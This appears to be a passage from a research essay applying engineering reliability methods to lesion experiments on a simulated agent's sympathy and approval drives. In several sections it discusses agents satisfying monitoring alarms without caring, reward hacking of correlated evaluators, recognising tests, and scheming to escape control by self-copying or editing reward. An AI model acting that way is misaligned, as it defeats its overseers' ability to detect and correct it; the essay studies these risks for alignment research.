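Low arousal explains the enjoyment of cruelty even less well. If arousal multiplies every reward from the circuit, lowering it should weaken spite as much as compassion. Shifting the friend/enemy parameter towards "enemy" fits the questionnaires better. However, the questions about cruelty included using others for personal gain, which is almost part of the definition of psychopathy, so some of the correlation was inevitable. The respondents were also ordinary adults and students, while Byrnes's explanation concerns people with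 a disorder. He thinks people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder include a second group, whose main problem is anger, and a questionnaire might mix the two groups.

A questionnaire also can't show why people enjoy admiration. Foulkes and colleagues suggest that manipulative people value it because admirers are easier to exploit. They also cite evidence that people with psychopathic traits report more public acts of helping but fewer anonymous ones. A strategic cooperator and an approval seeker would both behave that way. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to change what the audience admires or remove its power to reward the agent.

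### Cooperation after brain damage

Brain damage can also affect cooperation and concern for others in opposite ways. In the handle-squeezing experiment from *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024), patients with ventromedial damage earned less for a stranger but not for themselves. This experiment comes close to the one-off test, because the stranger was anonymous and could not repay them.

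Wills, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable contributions of the prefrontal cortex in group-based cooperation*, found that patients with damage to the same region cooperated more than other people in a public goods game, where each player decides whether to keep some money or contribute it to the group. If the two groups of patients had similar damage, they would resemble the uncaring cooperator, which works less for a stranger but contributes readily to a group.

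There are other explanations. The two groups may have had damage in different parts of the region, and damage to those parts had opposite effects on helping in the handle experiment. Lockwood and colleagues also point out that in economic games both the cost to oneself and the benefit to others are money, so a patient who values money differently may appear more or less generous. Contributing to a group isn't always strategic either, since a selfish player may do better by keeping the money while others contribute.

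Damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher on the side of the frontal lobes, had the opposite effect in the public goods game, making patients less likely to cooperate. According to Quartz's *A psychology experiment unexpectedly discovered a man who can't cooperate*, participants overall shared their money 38.5% of the time, but one man who had lost the entire region never did. Jay Van Bavel, one of the researchers, attributes the effect to a loss of self-control, because people have to restrain an impulse to take the money in order to cooperate.

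If he is right, the patients may have cared about others as much as before and lost only the ability to act on that care. A selfish player who had cooperated for long-term gain would also stop cooperating after losing self-control, so we cannot tell from the game alone which motive the damage interrupted. In an artificial agent, the experimenter can remove foresight and leave the social circuit intact, then check whether the partner's relief still produces reward.

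## Using the results to set redundancy and monitoring

A lesion shows what happens when a part is missing. To decide which parts to back up and which to monitor, a designer also needs to know how often each part is likely to fail and how soon anyone would notice. Engineers make the same decisions about pumps and valves in nuclear power plants, and their methods for ranking components can use lesion results directly.

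### Three measures of importance

Consider again the trained agent whose helping requires C (the signal for another's feelings) and at least one of A (the innate detectors) and B (the presence predictor). Suppose each part has a 1% chance of failing in a month, independently of the others. The probability that the circuit fails is then

1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0101

Nearly all of this comes from C, because A and B fail together only once in 10,000 months.

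Rausand's *Component Importance* defines several measures for comparing parts. Birnbaum importance is the chance that the system works if the part works, minus the chance that the system works if the part has failed. For C, this is 0.9999 − 0 = 0.9999. For A, it is 0.9900 − 0.9801 = 0.0099. Removing A from an intact agent has no effect, but A's importance is slightly above zero because B might already have failed.

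A part's risk achievement worth (RAW) is the probability that the system fails when that part has failed, divided by the ordinary probability that the system fails. It is 1/0.0101 ≈ 99 for C and 0.0199/0.0101 ≈ 2 for A.

Minimal cut sets are the smallest groups of parts whose joint failure stops the system. This circuit has two, C alone and A with B. A part's Fussell–Vesely importance is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing it has failed, given that the system has failed. It is about 0.99 for C and 0.01 for A, so someone repairing the circuit should check C first.

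RAW is the closest of the three to a lesion, and Rausand recommends it for judging parts that someone removes from a system. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (1983), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Vesely, Davis and colleagues use RAW to find the features most important for keeping risk at its present level. To choose improvements, they use risk reduction worth, which compares the present risk with the risk if the part never failed. If C never failed, the circuit would be about 100 times less likely to fail, while a perfect A would lower the probability of failure by only 1%.

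After testing every combination of lesions, an experimenter can calculate all these measures without further runs by weighting each result by the probability of that combination. The Shapley values, 2/3 for C and 1/6 for A, show a much smaller difference between the two parts. They equal the Birnbaum importance averaged evenly over reliabilities from 0 to 1, with all parts equally reliable. They therefore give a lot of weight to badly broken agents, which a designer hopes never to run.

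### Why a lesion effect cannot rank parts by itself

Now suppose that C is a simple line of code with a 0.01% chance of failing, while A and B each have a 10% chance. The circuit still fails with a probability of 0.0101, and every lesion gives the same result as before, but the importance measures are very different.

| Measure | C, if every part fails 1% of the time | A, if every part fails 1% of the time | C, if it fails 0.01% of the time | A, if A and B each fail 10% of the time |
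|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Risk achievement worth | 99 | 2 | 99 | 10 |
| Fussell–Vesely importance | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

C still has the highest RAW, because losing it would stop all helping. But A and B now cause 99% of the failures, so extra protection for C would prevent almost none of them. The lesion results alone can't distinguish these two agents.

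Nobody has failure data for a social-instinct circuit, so the experimenter would have to estimate failure probabilities by running intact agents in varied conditions and counting how often each part gives the wrong output. If a part never fails in *n* independent runs, we can be 95% confident only that its failure probability is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the probability is below 0.01 therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing that two parts fail together less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a joint failure.

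Thresholds for these measures also need to be chosen carefully. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) describes one scheme from American nuclear plants. A component counted as highly significant if its Fussell–Vesely importance exceeded 0.005 and its RAW exceeded 2. A Fussell–Vesely importance above 0.1 or a RAW above 100 was also enough alone.

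When every part fails 1% of the time, C easily qualifies, but A and B narrowly miss because their RAW is 1.97, even though losing both is as bad as losing C. The committee warns that a group of parts can be important even when none of them is important individually, and it calls the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary". It also notes that some plant operators instead look for success paths, which are sets of parts that are enough to keep the system working. Here C with A is one such path and C with B is another. If a designer could guarantee that every part on one path would work, the circuit would work even if the other parts failed.

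### Failures with a shared cause

All these figures assume that parts fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several parts at about the same time. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause, such as a design error, from the coupling factor, the shared feature that exposes all the parts to it. The coupling factor might be a common design, software, maintenance staff or location.

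The simplest way to include such failures is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction *β* of each part's failures come from causes that disable the whole group. The NRC considers it useful when there is little information about shared failures. If A and B each fail with probability *q*, they fail together with a probability of about

[(1 − *β*) × *q*]² + *β* × *q*

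With *q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the probability that both parts fail is 0.009² + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011, about eleven times the 0.0001 expected if they failed independently. Shared causes account for more than 90% of that probability.

A third recogniser of the same kind would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too. The probability that all three fail would still be about 0.0010. Halving *β* would lower the probability that both of the original pair fail to 0.0006. Backing up C would help the circuit as a whole most. Even if C and its backup also shared 10% of their failures, the circuit's failure probability would fall from 0.0111 to 0.0022.

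Ordinary lesions can't measure *β*, because the experimenter chooses which parts to remove. We have to estimate it from failures in undamaged agents. Suppose A and B each fail 100 times in 10,000 encounters. If they fail independently, we would expect them to fail together about once. Eleven joint failures would point to a *β* of about 10%.

In this example, learning that A has failed raises the chance that B has failed too from 1% to 11%. When inspectors find a defect in one component of a nuclear plant, the NRC similarly adjusts its estimate of common-cause failure for that component's backups. An engineer who finds a fault in the innate detectors should test the presence predictor before relying on it.

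### Duplicates and parts of different kinds

Rausand and Lundteigen describe an engineering checklist that gives a *β* of 1% to 10% for sensors. Learned components can have a much higher *β*. Two copies of a predictor with the same weights make the same mistakes on the same inputs. For those mistakes *β* is 100% and the second copy adds no protection, although it would still help if one machine crashed.

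Retraining the predictor from a new random start makes it a somewhat better backup. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) with reward models, networks that learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. They trained five base models from scratch on the same kind of data with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. Groups of reward models with different base models resisted exploitation better than groups that shared one, and both did better than single reward models. But all the members of a group shared some errors. For example, they all scored formulaic answers too highly, so assistants trained for helpfulness learned to overuse them. Two predictors trained on the same data are therefore weak backups for each other.

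Separate designers don't guarantee independence either. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write 48 versions of a missile-defence program and ran them all on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Letting three versions vote still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

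Language models also often give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or are highly accurate, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Engineers use the term diverse redundancy for what biologists call degeneracy. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) explains that its value depends on how strongly the parts' failures are correlated. B learns from A's signal, so A and B are a worse pair by this standard than they look. If A never responds to people in helmets, B may learn not to respond to them either. The pair therefore protects better against damage in an adult than against a gap present from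 the start. A designer could reduce this dependence by training B partly on another signal, such as human labels showing where people are.

Comparing backups with each other will not reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores from a group of evaluators can't identify shared error without an outside reference or further assumptions. They also calculate how many independent evaluators a group of *J* is worth when the average correlation between errors is *ρ*:

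effective number = *J* / [1 + (*J* − 1) × *ρ*]

With a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 2. In a simulation, evaluators can also be checked against the partner's true need, which is known.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure called redundancy effectiveness, which is the reliability gain a group of parts achieves divided by the gain expected if the parts failed independently. A similar calculation for A and B gives (0.01 − 0.0011)/(0.01 − 0.0001), or about 90%. The pair still fails together eleven times as often as independent parts would, so an experimenter should report the joint failure probability as well.

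### An alarm on the caring signal

A backup can keep an agent helping after it has stopped caring. Self-interest often does this, as the comparison with strategic cooperators showed. A part of the agent might do it too, such as a built-in reward for hearing contented squeaks. This reward could keep the agent feeding its partner after C failed, but the agent would then want the squeaks and have no concern for the partner. The main rule for designers is that any backup that preserves cooperation without preserving caring needs an alarm on the caring signal itself.

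Suppose C has a 1% chance of failing each month, and the agent's selfish reasons to help disappear only once a year. An observer who watches only the agent's behaviour would discover a failure after six months on average. If each failure were repaired once discovered, the agent would spend about 6% of its time not caring about anyone. A daily check of the signal would find a failure after half a day on average and reduce this to less than 0.02%.

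The alarm has to compare the social reward with the amount that the partner's true condition should produce. A low level isn't enough to trigger it, because the agent normally feels little when everyone nearby is comfortable. An experimenter could show the agent a miserable friend each day and check that the punishment is close to the expected −0.4.

The alarm should go off even if it interrupts the useful work of an agent that is still helping and has done no harm. Selfish cooperation lasts only while it benefits the agent, and the designer may not know when that will change. The best design adds the alarm but keeps the selfish incentives, because they may limit the damage while people investigate.

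False alarms are a more practical problem. A failure rate of 1% a month is about one failure in 3,000 days. If the daily check detects 95% of failures and gives a false alarm on 1% of normal days, only about 3% of alarms will be real. If a second check also gives an alarm, the chance of a real failure rises to 75%, and a third alarm raises it above 99%, provided the errors are independent. The first alarm should therefore trigger another check, and a confirmed failure should restrict what the agent can do until someone repairs the fault.

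The alarm can also fail together with the circuit. If the feeling predictor predicts that a miserable friend is happy and the alarm uses the same prediction, neither the circuit nor the alarm will detect a problem. The alarm needs a separate source of information about the friend, such as the simulator's record or, outside a simulation, what the friend reports.

Designers should keep the alarm out of the agent's reward and hide its readings from the agent. Otherwise the agent may learn to satisfy the alarm without caring. Afrin and Shihab show that searching more options tends to find ones that an evaluator overrates, even if the evaluator is a group. Their upper limit on this error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options, so it is 41% higher for an agent that considers 10,000 plans than for one that considers 100.

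### Five ways sympathy can fail without damage

An alarm that tests the agent once a day may find that every part works and still miss an agent that ignores people in need. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which Sympathy Reward can fail in an undamaged brain:

1. A person may not be thinking about the sufferer at all.
2. They may pay attention without seeing a person, for example by focusing on a deformity instead of the face, or by thinking of the sufferer as an automaton.
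3. They may see the sufferer as an enemy.
4. They may see the sufferer as unimportant.
5. They may believe that the sufferer is doing well.

Each of these corresponds to a different variable in the pseudocode. The table uses the earlier example of a miserable friend, whose condition normally gives the agent a reward of −0.40.

| Failure | Reward in the example | What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
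| Inattention | 0 | Whom the agent is thinking about, beside a record of who is in need | It thinks about people less when they suffer |
| Not seeing a person | 0 | `flag`, whenever the agent is thinking about someone | The flag stays off |
| Seeing an enemy | +0.40 if `sign` becomes −1 | `sign` for each person, and what happened before it changed | It turns negative soon after someone needs help |
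| Seeing someone unimportant | −0.08 if `size` falls to 0.1 | `size` for each person | It is low for people who can't benefit the agent |
| Misjudging their welfare | −0.05 if `other_feels` reads −0.1 | `other_feels`, beside the person's true condition | Most errors make people seem better off than they are |

Logging only the total reward would not be enough, because a reward of zero could mean that the friend is content, the agent is looking elsewhere, or the flag has failed.

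The distress that can make people look away from a suffering friend also gives them a motive to cause the other four failures. Byrnes thinks they can persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, barely a person, unimportant, or doing fine.

With the earlier figures, an agent that helps loses 0.1 but relieves the whole punishment of 0.4, for a net gain of 0.3. If it loses only 0.01 by looking away and gets the same relief, its net gain is 0.39. An agent that simply maximises its reward will therefore look away.

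The experimenter can test whether a failure is motivated by comparing logs from times when the friend is well with logs from times when the friend is suffering. A faulty sensor should fail about equally often in both. If the agent thinks about its friend 40% of the time when the friend is well but only 10% when the friend is suffering, it is probably avoiding the friend's suffering. The comparison has to use the friend's true condition, because an agent that has avoided learning about the suffering will have no record of it.

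Extra recognisers won't prevent this failure, because they all stop responding when the agent looks away. In reliability terms, the agent's motive is a root cause and the circuit's dependence on attention is the coupling factor. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that Approval Reward helps, because it is pleasant to imagine being admired for one's compassion. Anxiety can also hold a person's attention against their will, and love or a general interest in other people may contribute.

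Compassion can depend on a part outside the sympathy circuit. If an engineer removed anxiety to make an agent calmer, the agent might start to ignore suffering even though its sympathy circuit still worked. To check for this, an experimenter could remove each drive outside the circuit and measure how long the agent attends to a friend in distress. A designer could also make helping easier, or add a signal that draws the agent's attention back to the sufferer.

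Sympathy can also respond to things that don't warrant it, as in Byrnes's example of someone trying to improve the welfare of teddy bears. The log should therefore include social reward that occurs when no person is involved, since an agent may neglect people while looking after objects.

### When more sympathy makes things worse

A backup for sympathy can also upset its balance with approval, which normally restrains people from overriding each other's wishes. Besides the secret antidepressants, Byrnes gives the examples of interfering with a struggle that someone finds meaningful and of forcing an unhappy person into an "experience machine" that provides pleasant illusions.

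Suppose the machine would raise someone's apparent happiness by 4 points, and the agent counts each point as 0.5 of its own. Sympathy then makes the act worth 2. If the expected disapproval is worth −3, the total is −1 and the agent respects the person's wishes. Now suppose a designer installs a second sympathy circuit as a backup and adds the two outputs. Sympathy is then worth 4 and the total becomes +1, so the backup makes the agent put the person in the machine even though nothing has failed.

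The designer can avoid this by keeping the second circuit on standby until the main one fails. The designer can also run three circuits and use the median of their outputs, so that a single silent circuit makes little difference. Both arrangements keep sympathy at its original strength, but they add parts that can fail. Rausand and Lundteigen recommend simple designs because complicated ones can contain unnoticed connections.

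Losing Approval Reward can be dangerous even if Sympathy Reward keeps its normal strength. In the example, the act is worth +2 once the expected disapproval disappears. Removing the eye-contact detector should weaken Approval Reward much more than Sympathy Reward. An experimenter who measured only sympathy would therefore give the detector a low priority, though it might rank near the top if they measured respect for people's wishes.

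The usual assumptions about importance don't hold for respect for people's wishes. If sympathy and approval fail independently 1% of the time, and the agent overrides people's wishes only when sympathy works and approval doesn't, the probability of an override is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Losing approval raises it to 0.99, so approval has a RAW of 100. Losing sympathy lowers it to zero, so sympathy has a RAW of 0. RAW should never fall below 1 in the systems Rausand calls coherent, where repairing a part can't make the system worse. Designers therefore need separate rankings for compassion and for respect for people's wishes.

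Stronger sympathy has other drawbacks. Byrnes notes that it can lead someone to help one person in a way that harms another, or to make a person feel better now and worse later. It also makes the agent easier to manipulate with a display of misery. To monitor the balance, the experimenter can log the share of social reward that arrives while the other person is thinking about the agent. If this share changes a lot while the agent's surroundings stay the same, that would be a reason to repeat the tests for overriding people's wishes and for flattery.

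### A worked priority table

To set priorities, a designer can multiply the severity of each failure by its likelihood and by the time it is likely to stay hidden:

priority = severity × failures per 1,000 days × average days hidden

Lesion experiments give the severity and the time hidden. Severity, on a scale of 1 to 10, is how badly the lesioned agent behaves when helping no longer benefits it. Time hidden is how long its everyday behaviour looks normal after the lesion. The likelihood comes from failures in undamaged agents. The numbers below are invented to show the method. The last column shows the values if a check reveals each failure after one day on average.

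| Failure | Severity | Failures per 1,000 days | Days hidden | Priority | Priority with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent looks away from suffering | 4 | 20 | 10 | 800 | 80 |
| C fails, but self-interest keeps the agent helping | 8 | 1 | 90 | 720 | 8 |
| A and B fail together, but self-interest keeps the agent helping | 8 | 1 | 90 | 720 | 8 |
| Agent sees helpless people as unimportant | 4 | 5 | 30 | 600 | 20 |
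| Agent does not see someone as a person | 8 | 2 | 30 | 480 | 16 |
| Agent misjudges people's welfare | 3 | 30 | 5 | 450 | 90 |
| Approval weakens while sympathy remains | 7 | 2 | 30 | 420 | 14 |
| A fails alone and B takes over | 1 | 9 | 30 | 270 | 9 |
| Agent comes to see a friend as an enemy | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 | 18 |
| C fails and helping stops | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

C appears twice because its failure has a priority of 720 when self-interest hides it and 8 when helping visibly stops. The joint failure of A and B ranks as high as the hidden failure of C, although removing A or B alone would not have stopped the helping.

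With the check in place, failures that used to stay hidden for months fall towards the bottom of the ranking, while misjudged welfare and looking away move to the top because they happen so often. More monitoring would do little for these two. The designer would have to make them rarer by training the feeling predictor on more varied people and making it easier for the agent to help.

The order also depends on guesses. If people noticed the hidden failure of C after 9 days instead of 90, its priority would fall from 720 to 72, second from the bottom. The designer can vary each number tenfold and see which failures stay near the top. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommends giving decision-makers the results of such sensitivity analyses along with the ranking.

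Multiplication can also rank a frequent minor failure above a rare severe one. A designer could guard against this by monitoring every failure with a severity of 8 or more, whatever its priority. In this table, that rule would add a permanent log of `sign`, because its failure turns a friend into an enemy, even though that failure ranks second from the bottom.

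## Judging whether a result carries over to a more capable agent

If removing an agent's concern for others stops it from helping, that may be only because the agent is too simple to see how helping could benefit it. A more capable agent with the same lesion could recognise the benefit and keep helping.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point by helping, and half of its partners give it 3 points in return five steps later. The agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step, so the returned points are worth 3 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.77 points to it when it helps. After a lesion removes its caring, its behaviour depends on two abilities.

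| Steps planned ahead | Remembers who repays | Helps partners who repay | Helps partners who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent that plans four steps ahead doesn't foresee the repayment. An agent that plans five steps ahead but can't remember who repays expects only 0.89 points, which is less than it gives up by helping. An agent that plans five steps ahead and can remember who repays helps half of its partners.

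An intact agent counts each point its partner receives as half a point of its own. Giving the partner 4 points therefore earns the agent a net 1 point even without repayment, so it helps everyone. An experimenter who tested only the three weaker agents would conclude that helping requires caring. If every partner repaid, an agent that planned five steps ahead would help as often with the lesion as without it.

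### Repeating the lesions as ability grows

The experimenter can repeat the same lesions while increasing the agent's memory, planning depth and ability to predict its partner, to find the level of capability at which helping returns. An agent that predicts its partner well can also guess which newcomers will repay it.

Three abilities at four levels each give 64 combinations. Testing the intact circuit and four lesions in every combination, with twenty random starts each, would take 6,400 runs. A smaller plan raises each ability alone from the lowest level, then raises all three together, which takes 13 combinations and 1,300 runs. The joint increases are necessary because, as in the example, raising one ability may have no effect unless another is raised too.

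At each capability level, the experimenter records how often the agent helps under ordinary incentives, then runs the motive tests, which remove its selfish reasons to help. The experimenter looks for the level at which lesioned agents help about as often as intact ones but still fail the motive tests. Above that level, how often an agent helps is almost no evidence of whether it cares.

| Helping by lesioned agents as ability rises | Motive tests | Likely meaning | Next step |
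|---|---|---|---|
| Stays low | Fail | The agents can't cooperate strategically, or helping never benefits them | Increase the benefit of helping |
| Recovers | Fail | The agents have become strategic cooperators, and the part is load-bearing for caring | Put an alarm on the part |
| Recovers | Pass | Something else produces caring, or the agents recognise the tests | Disguise the tests and read the reward log |
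| Recovers, then falls | Fail | The agents have learned when exploiting a partner pays better | Record which partners they exploit |
| Never falls | Pass | The part has a backup or does not matter | Remove parts in combination |
| Any pattern, but intact agents start to fail the motive tests too | Fail | The circuit itself stops producing caring in more capable agents | Redesign the circuit before testing more lesions |

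Greater ability might undermine prosocial behaviour even in an agent with no lesions. Millidge allowed that a larger model might draw finer distinctions between itself and others, which could leave Byrnes's circuit without the shared concepts it needs. A more capable agent might also find harmful ways to satisfy its sympathy. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes expects a powerful AGI with only Sympathy Reward to keep people drugged.

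Tests on a small agent can't reveal this problem if its world contains no drugs. The experimenter could add an item that makes a partner happy but unable to move, and place it several steps away. If intact agents start using it on their partners as their planning improves, their sympathy has become dangerous without any lesion.

Byrnes reasons that very strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm every other motive and very weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing, so some strength in between should work, though he does not know which. Testing several strengths at each level of ability would show whether a strength that works in a less capable agent is too strong for a more capable one.

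### The danger of lesioning a capable agent

The most informative lesion would remove caring from a highly capable agent, but this would create the kind of agent that designers hope never to build. A full set of lesions to the nine-part circuit would create hundreds of such agents.

The results would also be hard to trust. Byrnes's essay *Reward Function Design* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to cooperate while secretly looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm, so an agent that always cooperates because it never finds such a chance can still be scheming. Byrnes also points out that it may be too late to correct an agent's values once it has copied itself out of the laboratory or edited its own reward function.

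Byrnes expects designers to face an uncaring agent. He imagines a team that already has a powerful, ruthless brain-like AGI and asks him what reward function to write. That team would be adding parts to an uncaring agent instead of removing them from a caring one. He assumes other groups would catch up within a year or two, perhaps within months, so researchers would need to finish most of the work on small agents beforehand.

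Before increasing the agents' abilities, the experimenter should decide where to stop. One reasonable limit is the level at which agents can tell test encounters from ordinary ones. The experimenter can find this level by rewarding separate copies of the agents for telling the two kinds of encounter apart. Even below this limit, lesioned agents should have no access to anything outside the simulation.

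Behaviour above the limit is hard to predict because helping can return suddenly. In the opening example, lesioned agents with a good memory never help at planning depths of one to four, but at a depth of five they help half of their partners.

A safer approach is to make strategic cooperation easy enough for a weak agent. If partners repay after two steps instead of five, an agent that plans only two steps ahead can cooperate for its own advantage. The experimenter can vary the delay and the planning depth together to test whether a lesioned agent helps known repayers when it can foresee the repayment and the repayment is worth more than 1 point. With the earlier figures, a repayment that takes more than ten steps is not worth waiting for, however far ahead the agent plans.

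A rule that holds in many weak agents is a better guide than a trend line to how a more capable agent will behave, but it covers only the kinds of self-interest that the simulation allows. A more capable agent might find other ways to serve itself, such as making its partner dependent on it.

Above the limit, the experimenter can still study intact agents. If an agent chooses by adding a social and a non-social value, the experimenter can log both and calculate the share of helpful acts that the non-social value would have produced alone. If this share rises from 10% to 90% as ability grows, the lesion would probably no longer stop the helping. This estimate of how much helping would survive the lesion may be too low, because an agent that lost its concern could learn new selfish reasons to help. The experimenter can measure this error in small agents by comparing the estimates with the results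 of real lesions.

### Social reasoning and emotion in language models

The nearest evidence from large systems comes from language models. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for units involved in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. They gave 20 models stories that required this ability, such as one about a man who doesn't know that someone has moved his keys, and similar stories that did not, such as one about a printed bus timetable that is out of date.

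They then zeroed up to 1% of each model's units, choosing those that responded most differently to the two kinds of story. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of the units that responded least differently. The main lesion reduced accuracy more than the control lesion did, both on theory-of-mind questions and on questions about implied meaning, but the control lesion still caused a drop about three quarters as large.

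The main lesion also made the models worse at keeping track of objects, so the lesioned units were not purely social. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible difference between small, medium and large models, but their margins of error were too wide to rule out a moderate one.

Other work also makes it hard to say what such units do. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) found that altering as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters changed its theory-of-mind performance, and that this interfered with how the model encodes word positions. As with the microprocessor's transistors, a part can be necessary for a social task while doing something more basic. *Large Language Models Lack Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2025) argues that GPT-4o's social reasoning does not come from a causal model of other minds.

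*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found representations of emotion concepts in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that strengthening or weakening them changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that these representations alter the model's output without reorganising its attention and motivation as emotions do in animals.

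*World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that averages of fixed word vectors, which record only how words occur together, reproduce much of the evidence that language models represent emotion concepts. This weakens the case that the representations are more than word associations, but it does not explain the changes in behaviour.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed emotion directions from two Qwen models while the models judged whether tweets were positive or negative. This lowered accuracy more than removing random directions that changed the models' activity by the same amount. The difference was 2.39 percentage points in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 1.10 points in one with 3 billion. On sentences from film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, neither statistically significant after correction. Two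 models are too few to establish a trend with model size.

A large effect on a representation may not mean a large effect on behaviour. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) found that silencing two to four neurons in each layer sharply reduced an internal measure of emotion, while silencing up to 128 reduced it little further. The measure captured internal activity, not whether the model treated anyone differently.

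*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) comes closer to separating caring from understanding. Steering a language model towards antisocial traits lowered its caring score from 5 to 4 but left most of its ability to recognise emotions intact. However, the scores came from a self-report questionnaire, and some conditions had only five trials.

In all of these studies, the researchers altered concepts of emotions and beliefs that a language model had already learned in training. In Byrnes's terms, they damaged the Learning Subsystem. They did not remove an innate drive, because a language model has no Steering Subsystem that produces reward as it runs. An agent with damaged concepts might no longer know what its partner feels, which would hamper a strategic cooperator as much as a caring agent.

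The closest thing to a drive in a language model is the reward its developers use in later training. A reader of Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* commented that researchers mostly probe the few existing reward schemes instead of trying new ones. An experimenter could train copies of one model with different parts of the reward left out, repeat this at several model sizes, and compare how the copies behave.

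Some existing experiments are suitable tests. In *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025), a model with altered internal units meets another model that needs help. The altered model can help the other, avoid it, apologise, tell a white lie or criticise. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) adapts the dictator game for language models.

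### The brain, the partners and the circumstances

A result that holds at every level of ability may still depend on a circuit that the brain does not have. Byrnes considers the compassion / spite circuit speculative and calls for maps of the brain's wiring and other experimental data to test it. By July 2026 he suspected that separate groups of hypothalamic cells handle friends and enemies, whereas the pseudocode uses one parameter for both. If he is right, either compassion or spite could fail without the other failing.

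Comparisons with patients could also test the circuit. In *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025), damaging different sub-networks of a language model reproduced the language problems of two kinds of aphasia, a disorder caused by brain injury. That model was not a copy of the brain, so matching a clinical pattern doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same.

A stricter test would set a lesion's strength using one symptom and then predict the others. For example, an experimenter could lower arousal until an agent responded as weakly to distress as psychopathic people do, then measure how much it enjoyed admiration and cruelty. Low arousal should reduce both, but Foulkes and colleagues found a different pattern in people. Byrnes plans to compare his theory with research on personality, because he thinks people differ in the strength of their innate drives. Simulated agents with drives of varying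 strength would provide predictions for that comparison.

Designers might also deliberately give an AGI a different circuit. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI learn about emotions by watching people, then having programmers find and label the relevant concepts. Such an agent would not need to train a predictor on its own feelings, so lesion results for that predictor and its learning-rate switch would not apply.

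Simulated partners are much easier to read than people. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, partners always expressed the same need in the same way, whereas people hide pain, exaggerate it and express it in different ways. The experimenter can add simulated partners that behave more like people, then let human volunteers control some of them. If the same lesions still reduce prosocial behaviour the most, the result is more likely to hold when the partners are people.

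An AGI would also have a different body and upbringing. To test whether these differences matter, the experimenter can give agents needs that their partners don't share, or raise them among partners who act ten times more slowly. If a part's importance changes under these conditions, the result for that part is unlikely to generalize.

Differences in power may matter most, and Byrnes argues both sides. People may behave well partly because they can always imagine getting caught, whereas a far more powerful agent could devise plans that nobody could discover. But people also take pride in their honesty, and can care how they would look to a cartoon character, whom they cannot manipulate. He concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only under certain conditions.

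As a reason for optimism, Byrnes cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he says stayed "pretty sane and humble" through decades of power in Singapore. One favourable case is weak evidence, and Byrnes accepts that Lee's power was not absolute. In a simulation, the experimenter can lower the chance that partners notice or punish misconduct from 50% to zero, and separately vary how often the agent receives real approval. This would show whether pride lasts without real approval or any risk of detection or punishment.

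### Whether an AGI should have these drives

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) gives the fullest answer to this question among the twenty essays Byrnes published between 11 December 2025 and the end of August 2026. It builds on the distinctions in *Reward Function Design*.

The earlier essay calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. Byrnes argues that nearly all existing reward functions are behaviourist and would eventually lead a powerful agent to scheme, because they can't punish undetected misconduct. Human social drives also respond to a person's own thoughts, such as the belief that a friend is suffering.

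By this definition, the homeostatic coupling in Yoshida and Man's agents is behaviourist, since it depends on the partner's energy or visible expression. Byrnes's argument therefore implies that a capable agent might exploit the coupling even when every part of it works. An experimenter could test this by giving some agents the coupling and others the compassion / spite circuit, then making both groups more capable.

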